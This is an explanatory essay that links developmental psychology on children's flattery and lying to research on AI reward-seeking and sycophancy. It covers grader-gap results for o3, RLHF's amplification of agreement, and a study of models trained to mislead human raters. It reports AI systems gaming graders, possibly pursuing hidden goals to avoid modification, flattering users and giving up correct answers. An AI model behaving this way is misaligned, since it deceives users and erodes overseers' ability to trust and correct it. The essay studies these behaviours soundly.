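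### Why varied training might matter

Differences in how varied the tasks are between training runs could explain such results. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

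Suppose a developer divides 100,000 training attempts evenly among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be rewarded in 10,000 attempts. With 1,000 kinds of task, it can be rewarded in only 100. The habit of working out what the grader is checking could be rewarded in any of the 100,000 attempts, however many kinds of task there are.

The habit of reasoning about reward still has to appear before a reward can strengthen it. In an earlier post, *Physics of RL*, Alexander Meinke uses a toy model to show that the rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to prevail. The boundary is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

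It is unclear whether this explains the contrast between o3 and Olmo, because the two models differ in many other ways. A proper test would be to train copies of one model with the same amount of computing power, some on a narrow set of tasks and others on a varied set, and then compare their grader gaps.

If the prediction is right, it is a problem for developers, who often vary the training to stop a model from learning the wrong lesson. In a well-known example that Højmark and colleagues cite, researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin, and the agent learned to run to the right. Moving the coin around during training would expose that mistake, because running to the right would no longer earn the reward. But it wouldn't expose a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward, because that model would earn the full reward wherever the coin was.

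### Whether reward becomes the goal

Even a large grader gap doesn't show that a model wants reward. Reward can shape a model without becoming its goal, as Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. The agent in the coin game earned high rewards for running to the right, which didn't require a concept of reward, let alone a desire for it.

Højmark and colleagues accept this point, and their definition of reward-seeking excludes a model that scores well without representing the grader. But their results give a reason not to be reassured by Turner's argument. The late o3 checkpoint changed its behavior when its beliefs about the grader changed, so it must have represented something about the grader. It could have represented the grader without valuing reward for its own sake.

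That leaves open where a model's reasoning about reward comes from. One explanation uses the term "demand characteristics", psychologists' name for cues that let people in an experiment guess its purpose and behave accordingly. For example, a volunteer who has read the experimenter's earlier papers may give her the result she seems to want, only to be a good subject.

On this account, a language model is like that volunteer. Its pretraining data includes text about reward models and safety tests, so when a task looks like a test, the model sometimes considers what the test is for. Real scoring is imperfect, so guessing what the grader checks sometimes gets a higher score, and training then makes the guessing more common, whether or not the model wants anything from the grader.

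The rise from 2.0% to 20.6% fits this explanation well, as does the Price equation, in which training can amplify a habit but can't create it. However, a model with hidden goals might also think more about evaluation as it became better at protecting those goals. The two explanations predict different behavior when a model has good reason to believe that nobody is testing it. If test-like cues trigger the reasoning about evaluation, that reasoning should fade, whereas a model with hidden goals should keep pursuing them, perhaps more openly.

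Some evidence favors the first prediction. Anthropic found that its model's internal signs of grader awareness were less active in ordinary use than in the relevant training environments. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model with its own goals would also have less reason to think about graders when there were none.

Højmark and colleagues distinguish between terminal reward-seeking, where a model pursues approval as an end in itself, and instrumental reward-seeking, where it pursues approval to protect something else, such as its chance of avoiding further modification. The distinction matters most when oversight disappears, because a terminal reward-seeker then has no approval to seek and becomes hard to predict, while an instrumental one can turn to its original goal.

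Schoen thinks nobody can currently tell whether the late o3 checkpoint was only seeking reward on the task in front of it. According to Schoen, people commonly assume that it was and therefore find it less worrying. The usual way to find out would be to give the model chances to reveal its aims honestly, but almost any mention of reward made it reason at length about what the testers wanted it to think they wanted. That reasoning could support nearly any interpretation. Researchers at OpenAI report that by the end of this kind of training, it was sometimes hard to tell even whether the model thought it was in training.

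One objection is that a model hiding long-term plans would not exploit an obvious flaw in a test, as this checkpoint did, because it might get caught and retrained. Schoen replies that the model could reasonably have expected to get away with it, because developers rarely respond to minor cheating with retraining that would remove a deeper goal. Schoen doubts that this model was pursuing such a plan, since it wasn't capable enough for long tasks, but developers are increasingly training models to carry out longer ones.

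## How knowledge of the evaluator turns into flattery

A learner can exploit an evaluator without a hidden plan, just by saying what the evaluator would like to hear. Many children start doing this at about four, and language models do it well enough that "sycophancy" is now a technical term for it. Researchers can demonstrate the behavior in both more easily than they can explain it.

### Praising the artist's drawing

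In 2007 the psychologists Genyue Fu and Kang Lee published an experiment in which children aged three to six rated drawings. Some of the drawings were by children and adults they knew, and others were by strangers. The children rated the drawings both with the artist in the room and with the artist away.

According to University of Toronto Magazine's *When Flattery Rears Its Head*, three-year-olds rated drawings consistently, regardless of who had made them or whether the artist was present. Half of the four-year-olds flattered the artist. Five- and six-year-olds gave both strangers and people they knew higher ratings when the artist was present, but they raised their ratings more for people they knew.

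To flatter an artist, a child has to expect that the artist will prefer a higher rating. This verdict prediction doesn't require understanding false beliefs, since a child could do it by learning that people like to hear their drawings praised. The split among four-year-olds appears at the age when many children start to pass false-belief tests, but a shared age is weak evidence that one ability produces the other.

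### Future favors, kindness or politeness

Lee suggests that adults flatter either to thank someone for a past kindness or to invest in future favors. He says nobody knows which the children were doing, but because the older ones flattered strangers, he thinks they were making "little social investments for future benefits". A reader of the magazine, Nina Truscott, wrote in to point out that both motives are selfish. She asked whether the child might just be kind and not want to hurt the artist's feelings.

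Children's flattery of strangers doesn't settle this, since strangers have feelings too. *Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management* (Chevallier, Molesworth and Happé, 2012) describes a follow-up by Fu and Lee in which six-year-olds raised their ratings more for people they were likely to meet again than for people they might never see again. An artist's feelings are as easy to hurt in either case, so this favors Lee's explanation. It isn't conclusive, because children may feel closer to someone they expect to see again and be kinder for that reason.

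Politeness is a third possibility. Chevallier and colleagues mention experiments in which preschoolers told an adult with a lipstick mark on her nose that she looked fine for a photograph, or said they were happy with a disappointing present. Parents teach children to say such things, and a child can follow the rule without considering what she'll gain or how the adult will feel. But a simple rule to be polite to artists wouldn't make children more generous to the ones they expect to meet again.

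Chevallier and colleagues used a version of the drawing task to ask whether flattery depends on understanding people or on caring about their company. They tested 36 boys aged 12 to 15, half of whom were autistic, and matched the two groups for age and IQ. Each boy rated ten drawings on a seven-point scale. A second experimenter then came in, leafed through the pile and asked him to rate two of them again. She said one of the two was hers.

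The non-autistic boys raised their rating of "her" drawing by an average of 1.0 point, and none of them lowered it. They hardly changed their rating of the other drawing. The autistic boys' average rating of "her" drawing rose by only 0.1, but their individual changes ranged from a three-point rise to a three-point drop, so some of them told the experimenter that her drawing was worse than they had first said.

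Boys who reported enjoying social situations more also flattered more, with a correlation of about 0.5 across the two groups. Enjoyment of physical pleasures didn't predict flattery. Chevallier and colleagues point out that someone can understand what another person wants to hear but have no interest in saying it. Their study can't show whether lack of understanding or lack of interest explains why some boys flattered less, since it is correlational and they didn't compare the boys' theory of mind. Still, the results make it harder to assume that a learner with a better model of its evaluator will automatically flatter more.

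Asking young children why people flatter reveals little, because six-year-olds evidently flatter years before they can explain it as an attempt to influence an audience. Watling and Banerjee describe research by Bennett and Yeeles in which children explained why a character had said something ingratiating. Before about age ten, children did not often answer that he wanted to influence his audience, for example so that a boy called Andrew would think he was nice and pick him for a team.

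### When an adult asks again

Children also defer to adults on questions that have a correct answer. *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2020) reviews several experiments in which an adult simply asked the same question twice. In one, children as young as four changed more than a quarter of their answers, and their accuracy fell. In another, four-year-olds changed their answers less often if the interviewer gave a reason for asking again.

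A child who changes an answer after an adult questions it may be making a sensible inference, even though the change looks like an attempt to please the adult. Suppose a child guesses which of two cups hides a sticker, and an adult who knows the answer asks, "Is that your final guess?" If adults readily say "yes" to right answers but avoid saying "no" to wrong ones, the question is a clue that the guess was wrong.

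Bonawitz and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule. When the two cups start out equally likely,

odds that the guess was wrong = P(adult asks again if it was wrong) / P(adult asks again if it was right)

Suppose an adult confirms 80% of right guesses, contradicts 30% of wrong ones and otherwise repeats her question. She then repeats it after 20% of right guesses and 70% of wrong ones, so when she does, the odds are 3.5 to 1 that the guess was wrong, and the child should switch. The repeated question would carry no information if she were as willing to contradict as to confirm, or if she didn't know where the sticker was.

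In three experiments with four- and five-year-olds, Bonawitz and colleagues found that children were more likely to change their answers when a knowledgeable adult repeated the question than when an ignorant one did. Forgetfulness or confusion can't easily explain this difference. A general wish to go along with adults can't easily explain it either, unless children particularly want to please adults who know the answer.

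Real parents may give children grounds for the inference. In recorded conversations between mothers and children aged two to six, the researchers found 226 answers that the mothers followed up. The mothers confirmed 64% of them, contradicted 12% and asked again after 25%. These counts alone don't prove that mothers avoid saying "no", because the children may have been right most of the time.

The same reasoning limits how often a child should change her answer. A child who is 95% sure of her answer starts with odds of 19 to 1 in its favor. After the adult in the example asks again, she should still be about 84% sure, so she should keep it. If she changes it anyway, she is either giving the adult's question too much weight or cares about something other than being right.

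### When a user asks "Are you sure?"

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues included a similar test in their 2023 paper, which found sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested. After the assistant answered a question, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants often abandoned correct answers. The wording matters for the comparison with children because this user openly disagrees, whereas the adult in the sticker game only asks.

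Newer models still give in when users push back. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on mathematics and medical questions with the SycEval benchmark. After answering, each model faced up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, from a simple denial to one with a citation. The finished versions abandoned correct answers at rates of 43% for SmolLM3, 46% for Tülu 3 and 68% for OLMo 3. These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

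A model that changes its answer may not be trying to please anyone. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that "Are you sure?" tests don't distinguish sycophancy from a lack of robustness. A model whose answers are unstable may change them whatever the user says. They also note that the word "sycophancy" implies an attempt to win approval, which these tests don't measure.

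A model might also be making the same inference as the children. In the conversations it was trained on, people probably question wrong answers more often than right ones. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure by Atwell and colleagues that accounts for this. The measure counts a shift toward the user's position as sycophantic only to the extent that it exceeds what Bayes' rule would justify. Atwell and colleagues used it to argue that rational updating doesn't fully explain sycophancy.

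The children's experiment suggests also varying what the user could know. A model that is only updating its beliefs should give way more to a user who has the answer key than to one who admits to guessing. If it gives way equally to both, pleasing the user or instability becomes the better explanation. An easy arithmetic problem makes the test sharper, because the model can check its own answer and has little reason to defer to anyone.

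### How training amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia, examines when training on a reward model makes a language model agree with false beliefs more often than before.

A model's sycophancy is the fraction of its answers that endorse the user's false belief, measured only on prompts in which the user signals one. Because the prompt reveals the belief, the model easily meets the accuracy threshold that limits a learner who has to guess what an evaluator thinks.

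Write *k* for 1/β, where β is the strength of RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model. A larger *k* means stronger pressure to score well. If training finds the exact optimum, it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(*k* × *r*), where *r* is the answer's reward, and then divides by a constant *Z* so that the probabilities add up to 1. High-scoring answers become more common at the expense of the rest. It follows that, for any one prompt,

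change in agreement = Cov(*A*, e^(*kr*)) / *Z*

where Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers carry larger weights, on average, than correcting ones. Agreement rises in exactly those cases.

When the pressure is weak, the formula simplifies. If the starting model agrees with probability *p*, then

change in agreement ≈ *k* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

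This has the same form as the Price equation for the spread of a trait during training. The difference in brackets is the mean reward gap.

Suppose that a user believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, and that every answer agreeing with this scores half a point more than every answer correcting it. The table shows how often the trained model agrees, depending on how often it agreed at the start:

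| Agreement before training | *k* = 1 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 65% | 97% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 7% | 60% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the first entry, agreement has a weight of 0.2 × e^0.5, or about 0.33, and correction has a weight of 0.8. Agreement therefore has 29% of the total weight. The approximate formula gives 28%.

A starting model that never varies its answer can't become sycophantic this way. Shapira and colleagues say that the effect is close to zero when the starting model is confident of the truth whatever the user thinks. If the pressure is strong, the model has to be very confident, because an answer it gives one time in a hundred can still become its most common answer, as the second row shows.

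Under strong pressure, the average reward can also mislead a developer about which answers training will favor. Suppose correcting answers always score 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 6, so that agreement scores 0.06 on average. At *k* = 0.5, training reduces agreement. At *k* = 1, training increases it despite the low average, because the exponential gives much more weight to the few charming answers that score 6.

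### Where the reward gap comes from

In this account, optimization only amplifies a bias that is already in the reward. Shapira and colleagues trace that bias to comparisons in which raters choose between an answer that agrees with a false belief and one that corrects it. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or two correcting ones, can't show whether raters favor agreement.

For each mixed pair, take the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer and convert it to log-odds. The average of these log-odds is the measure of labeler bias:

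*B* = average of ln(P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins))

If the reward model fits the raters' preferences exactly, the mean reward gap equals *B*. A gap of half a point, as in the Sydney example, corresponds to raters choosing agreement in only about 62% of mixed pairs. If the fit is imperfect, the gap is still positive as long as *B* is positive and large enough compared with the errors.

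Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without creating such a gap. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth it is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but *B* is slightly negative because the large disadvantage in the tenth pair outweighs the small advantages in the other nine.

Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might favor agreement. Raters may find a supportive answer kinder, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may hold the same false belief themselves, like the evaluators in the earlier worked example, who approved of answers that confirmed it. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this conjecture.

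How strongly do real raters prefer agreement? Sharma and colleagues found that answers matching the user's beliefs were more likely to win, even after they controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human comparisons and found a weaker and less consistent preference. They used a language model to score how agreeable each answer was, and compared the answers people had preferred with the alternatives:

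| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Many of these users were right, so preferring agreement was often appropriate. Invalid claims about morals and relationships are more telling. For these claims, preferred answers were more agreeable than the alternatives by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but less agreeable by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

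The contrast is compatible with the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, as Chatbot Arena's voters do. But the datasets also differ in their users, instructions and topics. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a dataset can cause problems even if its raters are sensible. If most users in it are right, the answers that agree with them will usually be better, and the reward model may learn that agreement is good in general.

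Shapira and colleagues also measured the gap directly. For each question containing a user's mistake, they had a model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored all the answers with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

They then increased the pressure by having a model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. As the theory predicts, when the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on those where it favored correction. The same reward model can therefore push a language model toward flattery on one question and honesty on another.

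### A penalty for agreement

The remedy that Shapira and colleagues derive is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

corrected reward = *r* − λ*A*

λ = the larger of 0 and (1/*k*) × ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀)

Here *m*₁ is the average of e^(*kr*) among agreeing answers, and *m*₀ is the same average among correcting answers. In the Sydney example, λ is half a point, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing. If the reward already favors correction, the penalty is zero.

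They prove that this produces the model closest to the ordinary RLHF result among those no more sycophantic than the starting model. Every agreeing answer to a prompt gets the same penalty, so training can still favor a clear agreeing answer over a muddled one.

To apply Shapira and colleagues' correction, developers need to know which beliefs are false and recognize when an answer endorses them. Endorsement can be subtle, and a language model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with the correction, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting a signal of agreement reduced sycophancy.

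Another limitation is that the correction only stops RLHF from making a model more sycophantic. A model that agreed with a false belief 20% of the time before training will still do so 20% of the time afterwards. This matters more the more sycophantic models already are when preference training begins.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models they tested are already very sycophantic. They chose SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 because the developers had released versions from each stage of training. Besides SycEval, they used two other tests. One measures whether a model sides with a user who has described their background and opinions. The other, ELEPHANT, covers advice and measures how far a model protects the user's self-image, for example by validating their feelings or accepting a doubtful premise.

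| Behavior | Model | Pretrained | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
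| Protects user's self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training.

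The three behaviors changed differently during training. Pretrained models were the most likely to abandon correct answers, and fine-tuning on example answers made them less likely to do so. Some of this early wavering may be the instability that Batzner and colleagues warn about. Protecting the user's self-image, however, became much more common after this fine-tuning.

The largest increase after the example stage came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, not from human preferences or examples. OLMo 3's tendency to side with the user's opinion rose by 11.7 points during this final stage. The cause is unknown, but agreement may have increased alongside something else that the rewards favored.

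Yang and colleagues then looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated answers siding with the user from answers that didn't, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. Example answers and preference data activated it about equally strongly, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many example answers. The four datasets that activated it most strongly in each model all came from the example stage.

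This evidence is weaker than the test scores. The highest-scoring texts tended to contain named characters and words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the direction may partly reflect cheerfulness. When the researchers strengthened the direction inside OLMo 3, the model's answers became barely more sycophantic. The number of examples a model sees also doesn't measure how much each kind of example changes it, particularly when the training methods differ.

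### Whether both papers can be right

Shapira and colleagues study how one stage of training changes sycophancy in a given starting model, while Yang and colleagues mainly measure how sycophantic models are after successive stages. Shapira and colleagues' theorem can't show how the starting model became sycophantic in the first place. Yang and colleagues' test scores can show when sycophancy appeared, but an average score can hide a reward that encourages sycophancy on some prompts and discourages it on others.

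Despite the paper's title, the theory doesn't predict that RLHF will always increase sycophancy. If the reward favors agreement on 30% to 40% of prompts and correction on the rest, the overall effect could easily be small or negative. Yang and colleagues found a mixture of small rises and falls. In the preference data for all three of their models, the preferred answers activated the sycophancy direction more than the rejected ones did, which is a sign of the bias that Shapira and colleagues describe.

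The papers do disagree about the usual explanation that chatbots flatter mainly because of human raters. The test scores are strong evidence against it for these three models. But the models are small, and a sizable part of their example answers came from other models that had themselves been through preference training. Human approval could therefore have shaped the examples before SmolLM3, OLMo 3 or Tülu 3 learned from them, much as a child can pick up flattery from an older sister whom adults have praised for it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

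A model can look sycophantic on one test and not on another. Ye and colleagues note that SycEval ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested, while ELEPHANT ranked it as the least. In their survey of 106 experts, 94% agreed that sycophancy was a significant problem, but the experts disagreed substantially about which behaviors counted. Most counted praise for a user's character, but they were more divided over softened criticism, which is often just polite.

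### Weighing honesty against kindness

Psychologists have a mathematical model of good manners. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, consider a speaker, Ann, whose friend Bob has recited a poem and asked what she thought. Ann privately gives it a rating from zero to three hearts. She can call it terrible, bad, good or amazing, or use the negative of any of these, such as "not bad". The model assigns each remark a value:

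value = *a* × information + *b* × kindness + *c* × self-presentation − effort

Information is the logarithm of the probability that Bob will infer Ann's true rating. Kindness is the number of hearts he will think she gave him, on average. Self-presentation is the logarithm of the probability that he will think she has the balance of honesty and kindness she wants to project. Longer remarks take more effort. Ann usually chooses the remark with the highest value.

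Suppose the poem deserves zero hearts, and that self-presentation and effort don't matter. If Ann calls it terrible, Bob is 90% sure of the true rating and expects 0.1 hearts. If she calls it amazing, he gives the true rating a 1% probability and expects 2.8 hearts. With these made-up numbers, and weights that add up to 1, Ann should lie if kindness has more than 62.5% of the weight.

The self-presentation term matters because Bob can wonder whether Ann was just being nice. If she says "amazing", either the poem was good or she cares a lot about his feelings, whereas he can safely believe her if she says "terrible". A speaker who mainly wants to seem kind therefore exaggerates her praise, and one who wants to seem honest is blunt. A speaker who wants to seem both honest and kind prefers vaguer remarks such as "It wasn't amazing".

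This lets us state the dispute over Fu and Lee's children more exactly. A child might raise a rating to spare the artist's feelings, which corresponds to the kindness term, or to make the artist like her, which is closer to self-presentation. Both motives lead to the same praise in many situations, so we can't tell them apart from a single rating. They could lead to different praise if the artist had reason to doubt the child's sincerity.

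Yoon and colleagues found that the full model predicted adults' choices accurately and did better than versions without one or more of the three goals. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the weights that best fit those adults. Whatever their instructions, people cared a good deal about how they would come across. Self-presentation had a weight of 0.62 when they were trying to be informative, 0.44 when trying to be kind and 0.54 when trying to be both.

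Murthy and colleagues gave language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI similar stories and fitted the same equation to their choices. Without special instructions, versions that reasoned before answering projected more concern for being informative and less for being kind than versions that didn't. Instructions to be informative or kind changed the models' choices in the expected directions, but more sharply than they changed people's.

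The researchers had guessed that sycophancy would appear as a heavy weight on looking kind and little weight on being informative or actually being kind. All three companies' models showed this pattern when told to make someone feel good instead of giving informative feedback. Because the models were told to do this, the result doesn't show that the same weights describe a model that flatters unprompted. A good fit also means only that the model's choices resemble those of a speaker who imagines Bob wondering about Ann's motives; the model itself may not imagine this. Separately, Zhao's *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* found that models with at least 70 billion parameters reproduced key features of human politeness.

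Murthy and colleagues also tracked the weights while training two open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, on two sets of preferences. HH-RLHF, which emphasizes helpfulness and harmlessness, led to more weight on kindness, while UltraFeedback, which emphasizes truthfulness and following instructions, led to more weight on information. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model still seemed to matter more than the choice of preferences, and the two models didn't converge.

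This fits Yang and colleagues' conclusion that much of a model's character forms before preference training. But Murthy and colleagues started with the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama, which their developers had already trained on preferences. Some of the starting model's apparent influence may therefore come from earlier evaluators.

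## How knowledge of the evaluator turns into deception and manipulation

A learner can win approval it hasn't earned by saying what pleases the evaluator, hiding what would displease the evaluator, or changing what the evaluator believes or wants. A boy who has broken his father's favorite cup might praise his father's cooking, push the pieces under the sofa, or say that the dog did it. He might also persuade his father that the cup was ugly and not worth being angry about.

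If the boy flatters his father, the father can still notice that the cup is gone. Hiding the pieces or blaming the dog works only while the father is wrong about what happened. If the boy talks him out of liking the cup, the father may know all the facts, but he no longer judges by the standard he started with.

A child can hide the pieces just by predicting that the father will be angry, but to blame the dog, the child seems to need to understand that the father can hold a false belief. Many psychologists think that lying depends on this understanding, and the evidence supports a weaker version of that claim.

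### Deception before age three

Parents report deception in children well before most children can pass a false-belief test. *The early deception survey (EDS)* (Hoicka, Prouten and Matthews, 2026) collected parents' reports of 16 kinds of deception in children under four, the earliest at eight months. It estimates that a quarter of children have engaged in at least one kind by 10 months, half by 16 months and three quarters by their second birthday.

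The University of Bristol's *Research shows some babies can grasp art of deception* describes two-year-olds who pretend not to hear that it is time to tidy up, or shake their heads when asked whether they ate the chocolate. It also describes three-year-olds who say that a ghost ate the chocolate, or who truthfully complain that a sibling hit them but leave out who hit first.

A toddler can do much of this without any idea of what a parent believes. If she has been scolded for eating chocolate at the table but not under it, she can learn to go under the table. She can also learn that shaking her head ends an unwelcome question. Hoicka and her colleagues looked for these simple forms of deception because chimpanzees, antelopes and birds also deceive.

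Parents may see deceit where a child wasn't listening. Parents agreed well with each other but poorly with nursery staff, although the comparison with staff included only ten cases. The survey scores were also unrelated to 85 children's performance on laboratory deception tasks, but those tasks may measure something different from sneaking chocolate at home.

Adolescents and adults can also fool someone without being able to predict what that person will do. The review *Deceptive behaviour in autism* describes a study in which 6 of 14 autistic adolescents and adults succeeded at a deception game. Only 2 of those 6 could say where their opponent would then look for the hidden object.

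If lying means deliberately giving someone a false belief, it requires some concept of belief, but merely misleading someone, as Clever Hans did, doesn't.

### Teaching honest children about beliefs

The best evidence that theory of mind leads to lying comes from an experiment that Xiao Pan Ding, Genyue Fu, Kang Lee and colleagues published in 2015. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, they first looked for three-year-olds who never lied, using a hiding game much like the one in the ten-day study. A child could win a candy only by lying about where it was, and had to win ten candies to keep a favorite sticker. Forty-two children told the truth in all ten rounds and lost every candy.

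The researchers randomly assigned these children to two groups, each of which had six sessions over about two weeks. In the first group, a child might open a pencil box, find no pencils inside, and then work out what somebody who hadn't looked would expect to find. The second group practiced reasoning about quantities. Only the first group improved on theory-of-mind tests.

South Carolina Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015) reports that when the children played the hiding game again, those who had learned about beliefs lied in about 6 rounds out of 10, while the other children lied in fewer than 2. The effect of the lessons lasted more than a month.

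Both groups could win the same prize from the same kind of opponent, so the lessons are the obvious explanation for the difference. The experiment shows that teaching children about beliefs makes them lie more. Tania Lombrozo, the psychologist who wrote that article for the American broadcaster NPR, concludes that verbal deception requires a basic theory of mind, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The children who weren't taught about beliefs also started to lie, and they lied more and more over six days of further play. Practice with the game may have been enough for some of them, as it seems to have been for the children who discovered deception over ten days.

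Studies that follow children without teaching them anything give less consistent results. *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children* (Wang, Gao and Shao, 2024) tested 104 children three times, four months apart. Children who understood false beliefs better at one session tended to lie more at a later one, even after the researchers allowed for age, family background, verbal ability and self-control. Earlier lying didn't predict later understanding of false beliefs.

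Wang and colleagues also describe two studies whose results conflict with theirs. One tested children at about four and again at six, and found no link between lying and theory of mind. The other tested three- and four-year-olds and found that false-belief understanding didn't predict lying, but simpler knowledge did, such as knowing that different people want different things. A child who knows that her opponent wants the candy, and that the opponent hasn't seen where it is, may already know enough to win.

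### What a small correlation means

Two meta-analyses found a positive correlation between lying and theory of mind. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) covered 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found a correlation of 0.23. *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children* (2021) covered 47 papers with 5,099 participants aged 2 to 19 and found a correlation of 0.17.

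With correlations of 0.23 and 0.17, a straight-line prediction from one measure accounts for about 5% and 3% of the variation in the other (the square of each correlation). If both scores follow a bell curve, a child in the upper half for theory of mind has a 57% chance of being in the upper half for lying when the correlation is 0.23, and a 55% chance when it is 0.17. The chance would be 50% with no relationship, so a teacher couldn't use false-belief scores to pick out the liars in a class.

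A small correlation doesn't mean that theory of mind is unimportant, however. Imagine two nurseries in which half of the children understand false beliefs:

| Nursery | Children who understand and lie | Children who don't understand and lie | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying requires understanding, but few children want to lie | 10% | 0% | 0.23 |
| Understanding only makes lying more likely | 61.5% | 38.5% | 0.23 |

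The correlation is the same in both nurseries, even though no child in the first can lie without understanding false beliefs and many children in the second do. In the first nursery, the correlation is low because nine out of ten children who could lie don't. Unreliable tests would lower it further in both.

Lee and Imuta found that theory of mind was most strongly linked to keeping up a lie and most weakly linked to lying spontaneously. In one common test, an adult leaves a child alone with a hidden toy and later asks whether the child peeked. Saying "no" is easy, as is the toddler's head shake about the chocolate. To keep up the lie when asked to guess what the toy is, the child must remember that someone who hadn't peeked wouldn't know.

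### White lies about a bad present

People can also deceive an evaluator to spare the evaluator's feelings. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, gave nine- and ten-year-olds in China a disappointing present, such as a garbage bag or crumpled paper. The researcher who gave it said she had chosen it herself, then asked how they liked it. Afterwards, a second researcher asked whether they would like to trade it, and every child wanted something else.

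Gao and colleagues recruited 115 children but excluded 35 who told the white lie at the first test. Another 14 didn't complete the study. The other 66 had told the researcher that they didn't like her present. Most children can pass false-belief tests by age five, so a failure to understand false beliefs probably doesn't explain these children's honesty.

Half of the children then had four weekly classes built around stories of misunderstanding, persuasion, double bluff and joking. These children discussed what the characters believed and what one character could do or say to change another's mind. The rest read stories about physical events. Gao and colleagues scored theory of mind out of 8. They scored white lies out of 2, with one point for telling the lie and one for plausibly answering follow-up questions, such as what the child liked about the present.

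| Average score | Before | Two weeks after | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind, trained group | 3.88 | 6.47 | 3.81 |
| Theory of mind, other group | 3.88 | 3.52 | 4.12 |
| White lies, trained group | 0 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| White lies, other group | 0 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

In the trained group, white lies rose and fell along with theory of mind, as one would expect if lying depended on theory of mind. But the children's individual gains in theory of mind explained only 6.4% of the variation in their white lies two weeks after the classes. The test also used the same kinds of story as the classes, so part of the sharp rise may have come from practice with those stories.

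There are other possible explanations for the white lies. Each group had a different teacher, which could have affected the results. The classes may also have taught more than how minds work. In one of the stories about persuasion, a girl gets a turn on a swing by telling her friend that the friend's mother wants her home. Children who discuss such a story might understand belief better afterward, or they might just learn that people say such things.

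### Training a model to convince people

A language model's training data describes far more tricks than the one with the swing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. The models tested had about 7 billion parameters and are small and old by current standards.

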